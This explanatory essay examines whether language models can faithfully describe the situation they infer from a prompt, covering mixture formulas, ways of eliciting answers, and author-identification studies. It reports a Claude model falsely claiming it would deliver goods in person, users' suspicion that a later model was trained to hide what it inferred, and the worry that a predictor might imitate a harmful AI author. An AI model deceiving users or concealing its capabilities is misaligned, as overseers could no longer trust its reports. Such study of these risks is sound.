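# Can a language model say what situation it has inferred from a prompt?

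## What a model infers from a prompt, and what a faithful description of it would be

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To predict well, it has to respond to things the text leaves unstated, such as who wrote it and what kind of document it belongs to. A model asked about those things will usually give a fluent reply. That reply may describe what shapes the model's predictions, or it may be a sensible remark about the text that any reader could make.

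Consider an invented sentence as a prompt:

> The lights in the harbour went out at 9.40 on Tuesday night, and by morning three of the fishing boats were gone.

This could open a regional news report or a novel. In a news report, the next sentence probably gives a source, such as the police or the harbour master. In a novel, it might turn to a girl at a window who had counted the boats the evening before. The prompt doesn't settle which it is, but a predictor still has to assign probabilities to the possible next sentences, and the right probabilities are very different in the two cases. A model predicts text as if it had guessed the author, setting, purpose and kind of document, and these implied guesses make up its *inferred situation*. Its *stated description* is what it produces when asked about that situation. Its *continuation* is the text it produces when it carries on from the prompt,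 or the probabilities it gives to possible next text.

### Prediction, base models and assistants

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token given the tokens before it. To generate a longer text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

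Developers build a modern assistant in two stages (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). In pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and web forums. A network that has only been pre-trained is a *base model*. In post-training, developers feed it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*. *The Persona Selection Model* argues that such a model is still fundamentally a predictor, and that it now predicts what one particular character would say. In the formal statement of this view, called the *persona selection model*, post-training leaves a probability distribution over versions of that character, and the conversation narrows it further. The paper leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.

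Given the harbour sentence, a base model continues the story or the report. An instruction-tuned model that receives the sentence as a chat message may offer to edit it, because the situation it infers includes a user who sent the sentence for some reason. When asked where the sentence comes from, this model produces what an assistant would plausibly reply, which is a different prediction task from writing the next line.

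### The mixture formula

The usual idealisation treats the situation as a hidden variable. Let *x* be the prompt, *z* a situation and *y* a continuation. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

The first factor is the probability of each situation given the prompt. The second is the probability of the continuation if that situation were the true one. Suppose a model's predictions on the harbour sentence fit a weight of 0.7 on a news report and 0.3 on a novel, and let *y* be a next sentence that begins "Police said". If 40% of such news reports and 2% of such novels continue that way, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.286. Once those two words are in the text, they are also evidence about the situation, and by Bayes' rule the weight on the news report rises to 0.28/0.286, or about 98%. The inferred situation therefore changes as the text grows, even when the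 model wrote the new text itself.

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, build a theory of prompting on this picture. In their version, a writer first draws a hidden task, then writes the document token by token to fit it. After "Albert Einstein was", the words "German", "a physicist" and "wise" are all reasonable continuations. If the task is to name people's professions, "a physicist" becomes much more likely than the others, and a few earlier examples (Tesla and inventor, Newton and mathematician) are enough to indicate that task. They define the ambiguity of a prompt as one minus the probability of the most likely task, and they prove that further text reduces it on average.

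Their definition also puts a number on how far a one-line description can go wrong. Write *z\** for the likeliest situation. Subtracting its prediction from the full mixture leaves

$$p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x, z^*) = \sum_{z \neq z^*} p(z \mid x)\,\big[\,p(y \mid x, z) - p(y \mid x, z^*)\,\big].$$

Each bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed the ambiguity, 1 − *p*(*z\** | *x*). In the harbour example, the gap is 0.4 − 0.286 = 0.114 and the ambiguity is 0.3. Jiao and colleagues add a term for the network's imperfect training. Their guarantee for that term assumes a network whose width grows exponentially with document length, so the guarantee is best read as a result about ideal predictors.

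### Evidence that networks do something of the kind

Andreas gave the best-known version of this idea. He claims that when models predict the next word, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations causally influence what the models write.

Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and is unsigned. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long. On articles the network had not seen, a linear readout of its internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average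 internal state of A-type articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type. The network had learned to keep each article consistent with one author without being given any information about authors, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

For messier cases from real text, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable. It predicted the ratings (reduced to good or bad) with 92% accuracy, and forcing it high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas also cites work on questions to which most answers on the web are wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt introduced a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when it was full of conspiracy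 theories. The added text contained no facts bearing on the questions, so a natural explanation for the change is that the prompts implied different authors. Andreas cautions that the experiments find only narrow parts of an author's state, each useful for one task. He also points out that a model starts a text with no commitment to any set of beliefs and becomes committed token by token.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a capable predictor must simulate more than the writer, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They compare the process that gathers training text to a camera pointed at the world. A good predictor needs some model of the world and some model of the camera, meaning which documents reach the internet and which of those end up in the training data. On this view, "a news report from a coastal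 town" is shorthand for a guess about how a piece of text came to exist.

### A model of the model

The formula describes a network's outputs and doesn't imply that the network contains a variable *z*. On its own it places no constraint on those outputs, because any predictor satisfies it if a single situation is allowed to cover everything. It becomes informative only once someone specifies which situations are possible and what the prediction would be in each.

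People who use the formula tend to say that it need not describe literal machinery inside the model. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) writes the next-word distribution as the same kind of mixture, but adds that the hidden concept need not be explicitly represented in the network. Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as a kind of backward inference from a text to the states of the world most likely to have produced it. When a reader questioned this, one of them replied that they didn't expect the model to literally work this way and meant the description as a way of thinking about predictors.

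A model might not need an inner guess about the situation to predict what comes next. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, discuss a passage in which someone goes to a bar, meets old friends and orders a drink. A statistician can give the whole document a hidden context, "friends in a bar", that makes words like "beer" more likely, or can let the word "bar" directly affect the probability of a much later word. The paper's theory uses the hidden context, but either approach would work for this passage. Likewise, a clock time followed by a weekday may be more common in news reports than in novels, and a network could raise the probability of "Police said" from that cue alone, without internally representing "news report".

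The inference can also be partial. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory in which a prompt fixes some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender undecided until the next word is "king" or "queen". The harbour sentence fixes a coast and a night in the past but leaves the genre open. A question such as "is this news or fiction?" then asks a model to report a choice it may not have made in its predictions.

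Large networks do carry information about the kind of document. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) fed passages to Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, averaged its internal activations over each passage, and trained simple classifiers to identify the passage's category from those averages. On machine-written text in five categories, including narrative, the best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98 (the score combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). On web text in eight categories, including news reports, the best score was 0.71. Classifiers trained on a copy of the network with random weights did worse in both cases, so the results depend partly on what Mistral-7B had learned. The study does not show that the model's predictions depend on this information, because the researchers read the activations without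 altering them. Andreas did alter the state of his toy network, and its output changed.

### Accurate, faithful, complete, privileged

A stated description can be good or bad in four separate ways.

A description is *accurate* if it matches the true origin of the text. This is the easiest property to check, since the tester often knows where the text came from. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) gave the base model Llama-3-8B excerpts of fiction and a list of genres, and the model picked the right genre 57% of the time. That score doesn't measure how the model would have continued the excerpts. It might have labelled a science fiction excerpt as historical fiction and still continued it as science fiction.

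A description is *faithful* if it matches the inferred situation that drives the model's continuations, whether or not that situation is true of the text. Suppose the harbour sentence opens a novel. A model asked about its origin answers "the opening of a novel", perhaps because people who quote a single sentence and ask where it comes from are usually quoting literature. But when the same model continues the sentence, it repeatedly writes "Police said" and a paragraph of official statements. Its description is accurate but unfaithful. If the model instead answered "a local news report" and continued the sentence in the same way, its description would be inaccurate but faithful, because it would be wrong about the book but still give the user the information they needed about the model's predictions.

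Something like the second case may occur in deployed systems. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and red tie. A computer program can't do this, so the statement was false. They explain that in such episodes the network draws on human characters from its training data. If they are right, the answer fairly indicated which character the network was predicting.

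A description is *complete* if it includes everything in the inferred situation that affects the continuations. "A news report" may be faithful in what it includes but omit the country, the decade and the remaining 0.3 of weight on a novel. Ambiguity, as Jiao and colleagues define it, is an upper bound on the error from leaving out the less likely situations, and this bound is loose when the prompt is vague. If the prediction is divided between situations, an honest description would have to mention that. Based on the formula, one could check completeness by adding the description to the prompt and seeing whether the continuations stay the same.

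Finally, a description may rest on *privileged access*, meaning information about the model's own state that the model has and an outside reader of the same text lacks. A description can be faithful without it. Most people would guess that the harbour sentence comes from a news report or a novel, and another model could say so too without seeing the first model's internals. Researchers disagree about whether the definition of introspection should require privileged access. Comşa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), count a report as introspective if it is correct and the state it describes helped cause it. One of their examples is a model that correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting for how random its word choices are, by looking at what it had just written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*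 (2025) objects that introspection should give a system fairly reliable access to its own workings that a third party lacks, and anybody could have read that model's output. Under either definition, a faithful answer is useful to someone who wants to know how a model will continue a text. Privileged access matters most where an outside reader would guess wrong, because only there can the model's answer add anything. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds the evidence that models have such access mixed.

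*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a self-report accurate if it is correct about the model's internal state, which is closer to what "faithful" means here. The paper also requires *grounding*, which means that the report must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may be repeating its training without inspecting its architecture. A description of an inferred situation can be right by luck in the same way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests for grounding by changing a network's hidden states while leaving the visible text unchanged. A *confabulation* is a fluent, sincere-sounding account that did not come from the process it claims to describe, and readers may not be able to tell this from its wording.

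### Choosing what a predictor is conditioned on

This distinction matters in practice for an AI safety proposal by Hubinger and colleagues, who suggest getting useful work out of a predictor by controlling the situation it predicts from. A user would supply text that, if it had appeared in the world, would most probably have come from capable and well-meaning people. The user would then read the predictor's guess at what those people would write next. The difficulty is that a prompt supplies only observations, and the predictor must infer what best explains them.

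Their own trials, on OpenAI models that are now several generations old, show how much the output depends on the context the model fills in. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists, as a real article under that title might. When they relabelled it a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only its prediction of what a document claiming to have one would look like. Similarly, a prompt for a textbook "with endorsements" might describe a real textbook or an April Fools' joke.

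The worry becomes serious when the most likely author is a machine. An exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it was evidence of a computer. By the same reasoning, a prompt that calls for research beyond what people currently produce makes an AI author more probable. If the predicted author is an AI system with harmful aims, the continuation imitates what that system would write, and it may be persuasive. The user needs a faithful description of what the model has inferred. An accurate account of the prompt's origin would not help, because the prompt is made up and has no true origin of the kind it claims.

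*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers training a model on documents with tags, inserted at random points, that give each document's web address and date. A user could then open a tag anywhere in a text and read off the model's probabilities for the address and date. The paper lists as an open problem whether those probabilities would reveal what the model has inferred about the text it is predicting. If a model wasn't trained with such tags, the user needs slower methods, such as drawing many continuations and comparing them, or studying the network's internal states, which requires access to its weights. The user can also ask the model directly, which adds only one line to the prompt.

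The authors tried that too, by having GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI and then complete the words "This article was written by". When those words came at the end of the article, the model completed them with "an AI writer", which was true. When they came directly under the title, before the article began, it gave the name Sophia. The article's style may have changed the model's guess. But OpenAI had also trained this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to mention AI. Bylines at the end may also be more common in machine-written articles, in which case the position of the words would itself have made "an AI writer" a more likely completion.

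## How to put the question, and what each way of asking measures

To ask a model about a text, a tester has to add the question to the prompt, and the model then predicts what follows the text and the question together. Its reply is a prediction of what someone, such as the author, a commenter, a cataloguer or an assistant, would say next. These speakers know different things and have different reasons for answering, so the model's answers about a passage can vary with how the question is asked, even though its continuations of the passage alone stay the same.

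### What the question does to the context

Write *q* for the question and *a* for the answer. The mixture formula becomes

$$p(a \mid x, q) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, q)\, p(a \mid x, q, z),$$

and the question appears in both factors.

A question is evidence about the text it follows, because people ask different questions about different kinds of text. By Bayes' rule, *p*(*z* | *x*, *q*) is proportional to *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*q* | *x*, *z*). Suppose the harbour sentence gives a weight of 0.7 to a news report and 0.3 to a novel, and the question is "Which book is this from?" If that question follows one passage in 100 from novels and one in 1,000 from news reports, the weight on the novel rises from 0.3 to 0.003/0.0037, or 81%. A model that answers "a novel" may be correctly describing the situation it inferred after reading the question. Without the question, it would probably have continued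 the sentence as news.

The other factor depends on who is answering. Suppose a question carries no evidence, so the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3. A cataloguer can see the source and records what it is, so an ideal predictor gives "news report" a probability of 0.7 and "novel" 0.3. A forum commenter sees only the sentence, so if every sensible commenter would guess "news report", an ideal predictor gives that answer a probability close to 1. Both predictions are correct, but only the cataloguer's answers would recover the weights if sampled many times.

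The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes a case where both effects may be at work. The journalist Kelsey Piper pasted unpublished writing into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who wrote it. The model named Piper from 125 words of a draft about a television series. For a film review, Piper's prompt explained that the passage was part of a series of tests of how many words a model needs to identify an author. One reader objected that few people run such tests and Piper is known to be one of them, so the request alone might point to Piper. Another reader tried the test and at first got other names, mostly from a list of writers saved in that reader's account preferences. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. This result and a friend's trial on another computer rule out Piper's user account as the explanation, but not the wording of the request.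 Ruling that out would take a trial with a request Piper would be unlikely to make.

### Six ways of asking

| Way of asking | Wording, with the harbour sentence in place | Whose answer the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Byline | The sentence, then "Author:" | Whoever signs or publishes the text |
| Metadata header | "Section: Regional news", then the sentence | The publisher or archive that labels it |
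| Quoted discussion | The sentence in a forum post, then a reply that begins "I think this is from" | Another reader |
| Direct question | "What kind of text is this, and who wrote it?" in a chat | The Assistant character |
| Forced choice | Lettered options, then the probability of each letter | An exam candidate or the Assistant |
| Percentages | "Give the probability of each kind of text" | Someone who estimates in numbers |

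A **byline** adds one or two words and contains no question. It suits a base model, since many documents end this way. The model predicts what the document would print, which might be a pseudonym or "Staff reporter" and reveals little about setting or purpose. Adding the byline also makes it more likely that the text is a kind that ends with a signature. In the trial by Hubinger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 named a different author when the byline moved from the end of the article to the top. A tester can ask an instruction-tuned model to complete a quotation that ends in "comment by", which brings the task closer to ordinary text prediction. Base and tuned models differ in how well they do this.

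A **metadata header** normally comes before the text, so a tester has to work backwards to use it. They put each candidate header in front of the passage, add up the log-probabilities of the passage's tokens, and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose the harbour sentence has a log-probability of −61.0 after "Section: Regional news" and −62.5 after "Section: Fiction". The news header makes the sentence e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable. If the two headers are equally common, the probability of news is 82%. If the fiction header is three times as common, it is 60%. This method adds nothing after the passage, but it requires one run per candidate and access to the probabilities of supplied text, which many commercial services do not provide. It also covers only the headers the tester thought of.

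A **quoted discussion** lets a base model describe a situation in ordinary sentences. But the simulated commenter may be joking or showing off, or may expect any quotation to come from something famous, so the tester has to sample many replies and sort them by hand.

A **direct question** to an assistant is the easiest to ask. It works in any chat product, and the answer can cover author, setting and purpose at once. But the assistant may refuse. Piper had to prompt Claude more insistently about an old college application essay because it was reluctant to identify a student. *Truesight*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong for a benchmark of author inference, has no results yet, but it points out that a reply such as "I don't want to speculate" reveals nothing about what the model has inferred. A more insistent prompt may overcome the refusal, but every sentence added gives the model more evidence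 about who is asking and why.

The remedy in *Truesight* is a **forced choice**, if possible with probabilities read off the options. One run then gives a probability for every option, even when the model would have written a polite refusal. However, the tester has to choose the options, and listing "news report" and "novel" suggests to the model that the answer is one of the two. The order of the options can also matter. If "news report" gets 0.80 when listed first and 0.55 when listed second, the average is about 0.68, and the gap of 0.25 is a reason for caution about the method. It also helps to check the total probability on the letters that label the options. If A has 0.02, B has 0.01 and the rest is on words that begin a refusal, rescaling the letters to add up to one gives A 67%, even though the two letters together had only 3% of the probability.

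Any assistant can be asked for **percentages**, even without access to the probabilities with which the model picks its words. But the model generates the percentages as text, and nothing ties them to those probabilities. They are also easy to over-trust because they look like measurements.

### Asking about a prediction and measuring it

For the simplest situation, the next word in a sentence, a tester can compare a model's answer to a question directly with the prediction the question is about. Hu and Levy (2023) made this comparison in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A tester can give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The tester can also quote those words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are" after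 the question. A model that performed the second task perfectly would give identical numbers both times.

Hu and Levy set four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence, using 384 simple statements and 222 items from recent news;
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" (395 pairs);
- judging whether a single sentence is good English;
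- choosing the better of two sentences.

The last two tasks used the same 735 pairs of sentences. Hu and Levy worded each task in three ways and gave every version to six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They compared the results with probabilities measured directly.

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best score. The item-by-item correlation between values obtained by asking and by direct measurement weakened as the task moved away from predicting a word, and as the wording put more text between the sentence and the answer. "What kind of document is this?" is further from next-word prediction than any task tested, so if the trend continues, agreement on that question should be worse.

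In the same experiments, every model that did better than chance at judging sentences did better still when it saw both members of a pair. This suggests asking "news report or novel?" rather than "is this a news report?" Hu and Levy also conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about language doesn't show that it lacks the information. Likewise, a model that fails to name a text's genre may still have inferred it.

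Those models were small or are now old, and the difficulty partly goes away with scale. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They borrowed the idea from developmental psychology that a child may have an ability but fail a test of it because the question is confusing. One of their tests used passages whose last word can be predicted only from the whole passage. The models assigned the right word a higher probability when they continued the passage than when they were asked for the next word. This gap was smaller in larger models, and it also narrowed during training. In one seven-billion-parameter model, the score for continuing the passage levelled off early while the score for answering the question kept rising.

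Hu and Frank found a similar gap between producing an answer and choosing from fixed options. Having to produce the answer hurt smaller models' performance more on number puzzles, but this trend was not statistically reliable on trick arithmetic questions.

These results explain part of the problem, since a weak model may not understand the question. But Hu and Frank scored models against the right answer, and two methods can be right equally often while disagreeing about particular texts. That disagreement is what matters when studying the situation a model has inferred. Later comparisons used much larger models and questions with no single right answer, and the two methods still disagreed widely.

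### Option probabilities and stated percentages

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open instruction-tuned models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. In one version of the prompt, they told the model to simulate the answer of a typical respondent from a given country and reply with a single letter, and they recorded the probability of each letter. In the other version, they asked for the country's whole distribution of answers as a list of percentages. The most likely answer differed between the two versions on 37% of the questions.

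The percentages matched the real survey results more closely than the letter probabilities did, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The two methods were about equally good at finding the most common human answer, so the advantage came from how the percentages were spread across the options. On a measure of spread that runs from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (all options equal), the human answers averaged 0.77. The percentages were flatter, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the letter probabilities were far more concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

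Percentages spread evenly across the answers can match a population by accident. When the prompt named no country, the percentages from one of the models, OLMo-3.1-32B, were closer to the opinions of Mongolians than to those of almost any of the other 65 populations, although its training data contained virtually no Mongolian. Mongolian respondents were divided almost evenly on the questions, so evenly spread percentages matched them well.

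Liu and colleagues interpret the percentages as what a model knows about a group and the letter probabilities as how it behaves. The two prompts set slightly different tasks, which may account for some of the concentration, since a typical respondent gives the most common answer. This doesn't explain why the top answers differ. They propose taking a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models and three other sets of questions, this raised agreement with the top letter from 71.6% to 95.6%, but made the results slightly less close to the human data. A tester who has only the stated percentages can't compute this average, because it also requires the letter probabilities.

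Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, made a similar comparison by sampling. On nine tasks drawn from economic games and personality surveys, they repeatedly prompted models for one person's answer and collected the results. They also asked once for the distribution of answers across the population. In one of the games, a player decides how much of $100 to give to a stranger. Averaged over the first rounds of all the games, with choices rescaled to 0–100, Claude Opus 5's sampled answers were 26.7 points from the human distribution, while its stated distribution was 8.9 points away.

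The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the model's stated and sampled distributions must be at least 26.7 − 8.9, or about 18, points apart. The stated distribution described people well but was a poor description of how the model itself played.

Centaur-70B, which other researchers had trained further on psychology experiments, showed the reverse. Its samples were 16.9 points from the human data, and its stated distribution was 32.3 points away. Across the 17 models that Huang and colleagues compared, rankings by the two methods correlated at 0.51, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the other, with large exceptions. Part of the gap probably comes from whose answer the model is predicting. A prompt that begins "You are a player"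 calls for a single player's move, and an assistant may predict much the same move every time. The general-purpose models among the leaders reproduced only 53% to 70% of the spread in human answers, compared with 93% for Centaur-70B.

Neither study asked where a text came from, so the gap could be a different size for that question, but the same type of error could easily occur. A model asked about the harbour sentence might give 60% for a news report and 40% for a novel, because that is a reasonable estimate of where such sentences come from, and then write a news report in 95 of 100 continuations.

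Stated numbers can also err towards overconfidence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters of how models express confidence in factual answers. Steyvers and Peters found that stated confidence is less reliable than confidence recovered from token probabilities, and more likely to be too high.

Token probabilities have another problem, which is that the probability of the same answer can change with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took short factual answers from five open instruction-tuned models and measured the probability of each answer in different contexts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a confidence. The ranking of the answers by probability changed too. The models' stated confidence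 was better at separating right answers from wrong ones than token probability measured after the bare question, but worse than token probability measured after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Moving the marker "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the reply made little difference.

Kim and Kang conclude that no context gives a neutral baseline. When the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, the context had a much smaller effect on how well token probability separated right answers from wrong ones, which favors forced choice. But the confidence a model states also depends on how the tester words the option. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer in its usual form, the models stated a confidence 0.114 higher on average than for another accepted name for the same thing. A model may therefore state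 different confidence in "a news report" and "regional press coverage" for reasons unrelated to the situation it inferred.

Even a careful forced choice measures how a model would answer a multiple-choice question about the text. The probabilities of the answer letters are closer to the model's behaviour than a list of percentages is, but only to its behaviour when answering such a question. We need a separate measurement of what the model would write next with no question in the prompt.

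### A short protocol

1. **Ask and continue in separate contexts.** The tester copies the original prompt into two fresh sessions, asks the question in one and draws continuations in the other. If both happen in one session, the stated description becomes part of the text, and a model that has just written "this is a novel" will tend to continue with a novel. Saved preferences and memory should be off in both.
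2. **Use several wordings and at least two kinds of respondent**, such as a byline and a direct question. None of the wordings should presuppose an answer, as "which book?" does. If the answers change with the wording, the tester should report the range and treat no single answer as the model's view.
3. **Draw repeated samples, or read the option probabilities where the service provides them.** If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, the standard error of the measured share is about 10 percentage points with 20 samples and 5 with 100. More samples reduce this error but do nothing about a badly worded question.
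4. **In a forced choice, rotate the options and include "other".** A first round of open questions helps to find options that the tester had not considered. A large share for "other" means that the list is missing something, and the tester should follow it up with another open question.
5. **Keep the full prompt with the result**, including any system instructions, the order of the options, the number of refusals and the total probability on the listed letters.

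## How base and instruction-tuned models answer

Author identification is useful for comparing base and instruction-tuned models because the tester can know who wrote a text and give both kinds of model the same words. Users call this ability *truesight*, a term that also covers guesses about an author's job, native language or reasons for writing. The test measures whether an answer is accurate, but not whether it faithfully reports what the model inferred. Still, if a base model names the author and its tuned version doesn't, post-training has changed something about how the model gets from the text to its answer, and at least four changes could explain the difference.

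### Informal tests

In early 2026 a blogger gave ten chat models an unpublished post and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 answered correctly. Five others named Scott Alexander, a more famous blogger, and the last three each named someone else. A reader then pasted the post into the base model Llama 3.1 405B, added only "Author:", and got the blogger's pen name with a string of extra i's in the middle. The blogger traced the odd spelling to an old subscription form on the blog.

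The base model looks better here, but the comparison used a single post, the chat models had a different prompt, and nobody tried the tuned version of the same Llama model. The subscription form is another complication, since the model may have learned that this string tends to follow the blog's posts. That would still be a correct inference about the source, but "Author:" is an unusually good way to elicit it. Two years earlier, a prolific writer had reported that both GPT-4's base model and the public chat version could name the author of new comments, so tuning doesn't always remove the ability.

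In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 identified Kelsey Piper not only from the television draft but also from a school progress report and about 500 words of a fantasy novel, according to The Argument. It failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. But when given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel. Those guesses were wrong, but they suggest that the model had inferred the right social circle.

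Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, described a similar result for a much less prominent writer. Given two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject Stevens had hardly mentioned in public, Opus 4.7 named Stevens about 90% of the time. A day later it did so about 15% of the time, under what seemed to be the same conditions. Readers who tried to replicate the finding also got conflicting results. One failed on all four tries, two of them with Opus 4.7. Another had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended more on topic than on style. A third found that the supposedly private session still gave the model the user's approximate location. One reader pointed out that people who get a startling success are more likely to report it.

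The same writer later tried Opus 4.8 and got many more refusals and no correct names. Another user tried one essay on both models with the same prompt. Opus 4.7 succeeded immediately, while Opus 4.8 needed four turns of persuasion and then offered twenty names, all wrong. But Opus 4.8 did name this user from 500 words of a different unpublished post. Some users suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide what it could infer. Others pointed out that Opus 4.8 also did worse on an unrelated benchmark, which might mean a more general decline. We can't tell from these reports whether either explanation is right, because none of the users had access to the base model.

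### Author naming at scale

A much larger study shows that tuned models can be very good at identifying who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 18,677 texts, one at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. Of these, 15,136 were peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and the reviewers' names had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments.

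So Opus 4.8 did not mark the start of a lasting decline in Anthropic's models. Desai and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results don't show whether the base versions would have done even better.

The study also shows why single trials are hard to interpret. In five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's overall accuracy barely changed. It was right every time on 25% of the comments and wrong every time on 63%. On the remaining 12% the result varied between runs, so a user who tried one of those comments once could have seen either a right or a wrong answer.

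Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen. Fable 5.2 named 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of those by people with no such history. A model's rating of its familiarity with a name, from 0 to 3, was also a good predictor. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right for 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and for none by people it rated 0. Testers can therefore ask the model about the true author's name in a separate session. If the answer shows no familiarity with the name, that is enough to explain why the model failed to identify the author.

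Author naming also relies on more than style. Opus 5.5 was given five keywords for each of 34 recent papers and asked to name two researchers who work on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when it had the title and abstract, and to 76% when it read the full text and named an author directly. Reviewers were far easier to identify when their peer reviews cited their own work. *Truesight* proposes masking names and paraphrasing texts to isolate the contribution of style. Isolating style matters less for the question here, because a predictor can legitimately use any clue to who is writing.

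Desai and colleagues also found a link between naming people and writing like them. They had Opus 5.5 imitate 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and forum, and then asked it who had written the imitations. Of the accounts it rated as familiar, it recognised at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 it had identified from real comments, compared with 9 of the 219 it had failed to identify. This is some evidence that the model identifies people using knowledge it can also use when it writes. The evidence is indirect because Opus 5.5 was judging its own imitations and had written them from a name instead of continuing a text.

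### A controlled comparison

The best-controlled evidence on base and tuned models comes from an easier question, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, put this question to six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions. The German texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Both versions of each model received the same plain prompt, without chat formatting.

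Many of the models gave the same answer to nearly every text, so Laubrock compared the probabilities of the two answers instead. If a model can tell the texts apart, the probability of "AI" relative to the other answer should be higher for an AI text than for a human text. Laubrock's measure, d′, corresponds to the share of human–AI pairs that a model ranks correctly, where chance is 50%.

The tuned version did worse than the base model in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The best base-model result came from Gemma 3 12B, which ordered about 88% of the textbook summary pairs correctly, compared with 68% for its tuned version. The average scores were about 52% for the base models and 43% for the tuned ones. A score below 50% means the model treated signs of human writing as signs of AI. A general bias towards answering "human" can't explain such a score.

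Laubrock still found an average decline after rewording the question, with a fall in 39 of 54 comparisons, but individual results changed considerably. OLMo 2, one of the six models, improved on the chat messages after tuning. The size of the models is another reason for caution. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged almost none of the English texts written by humans.

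Post-training can also help. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The base model Apertus 1.5 8B ordered only about 27% of pairs correctly, while its tuned version ordered virtually all of them correctly. Laubrock also searched the instruction data of Apertus and OLMo 2 and found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether a text was written by a human or an AI.

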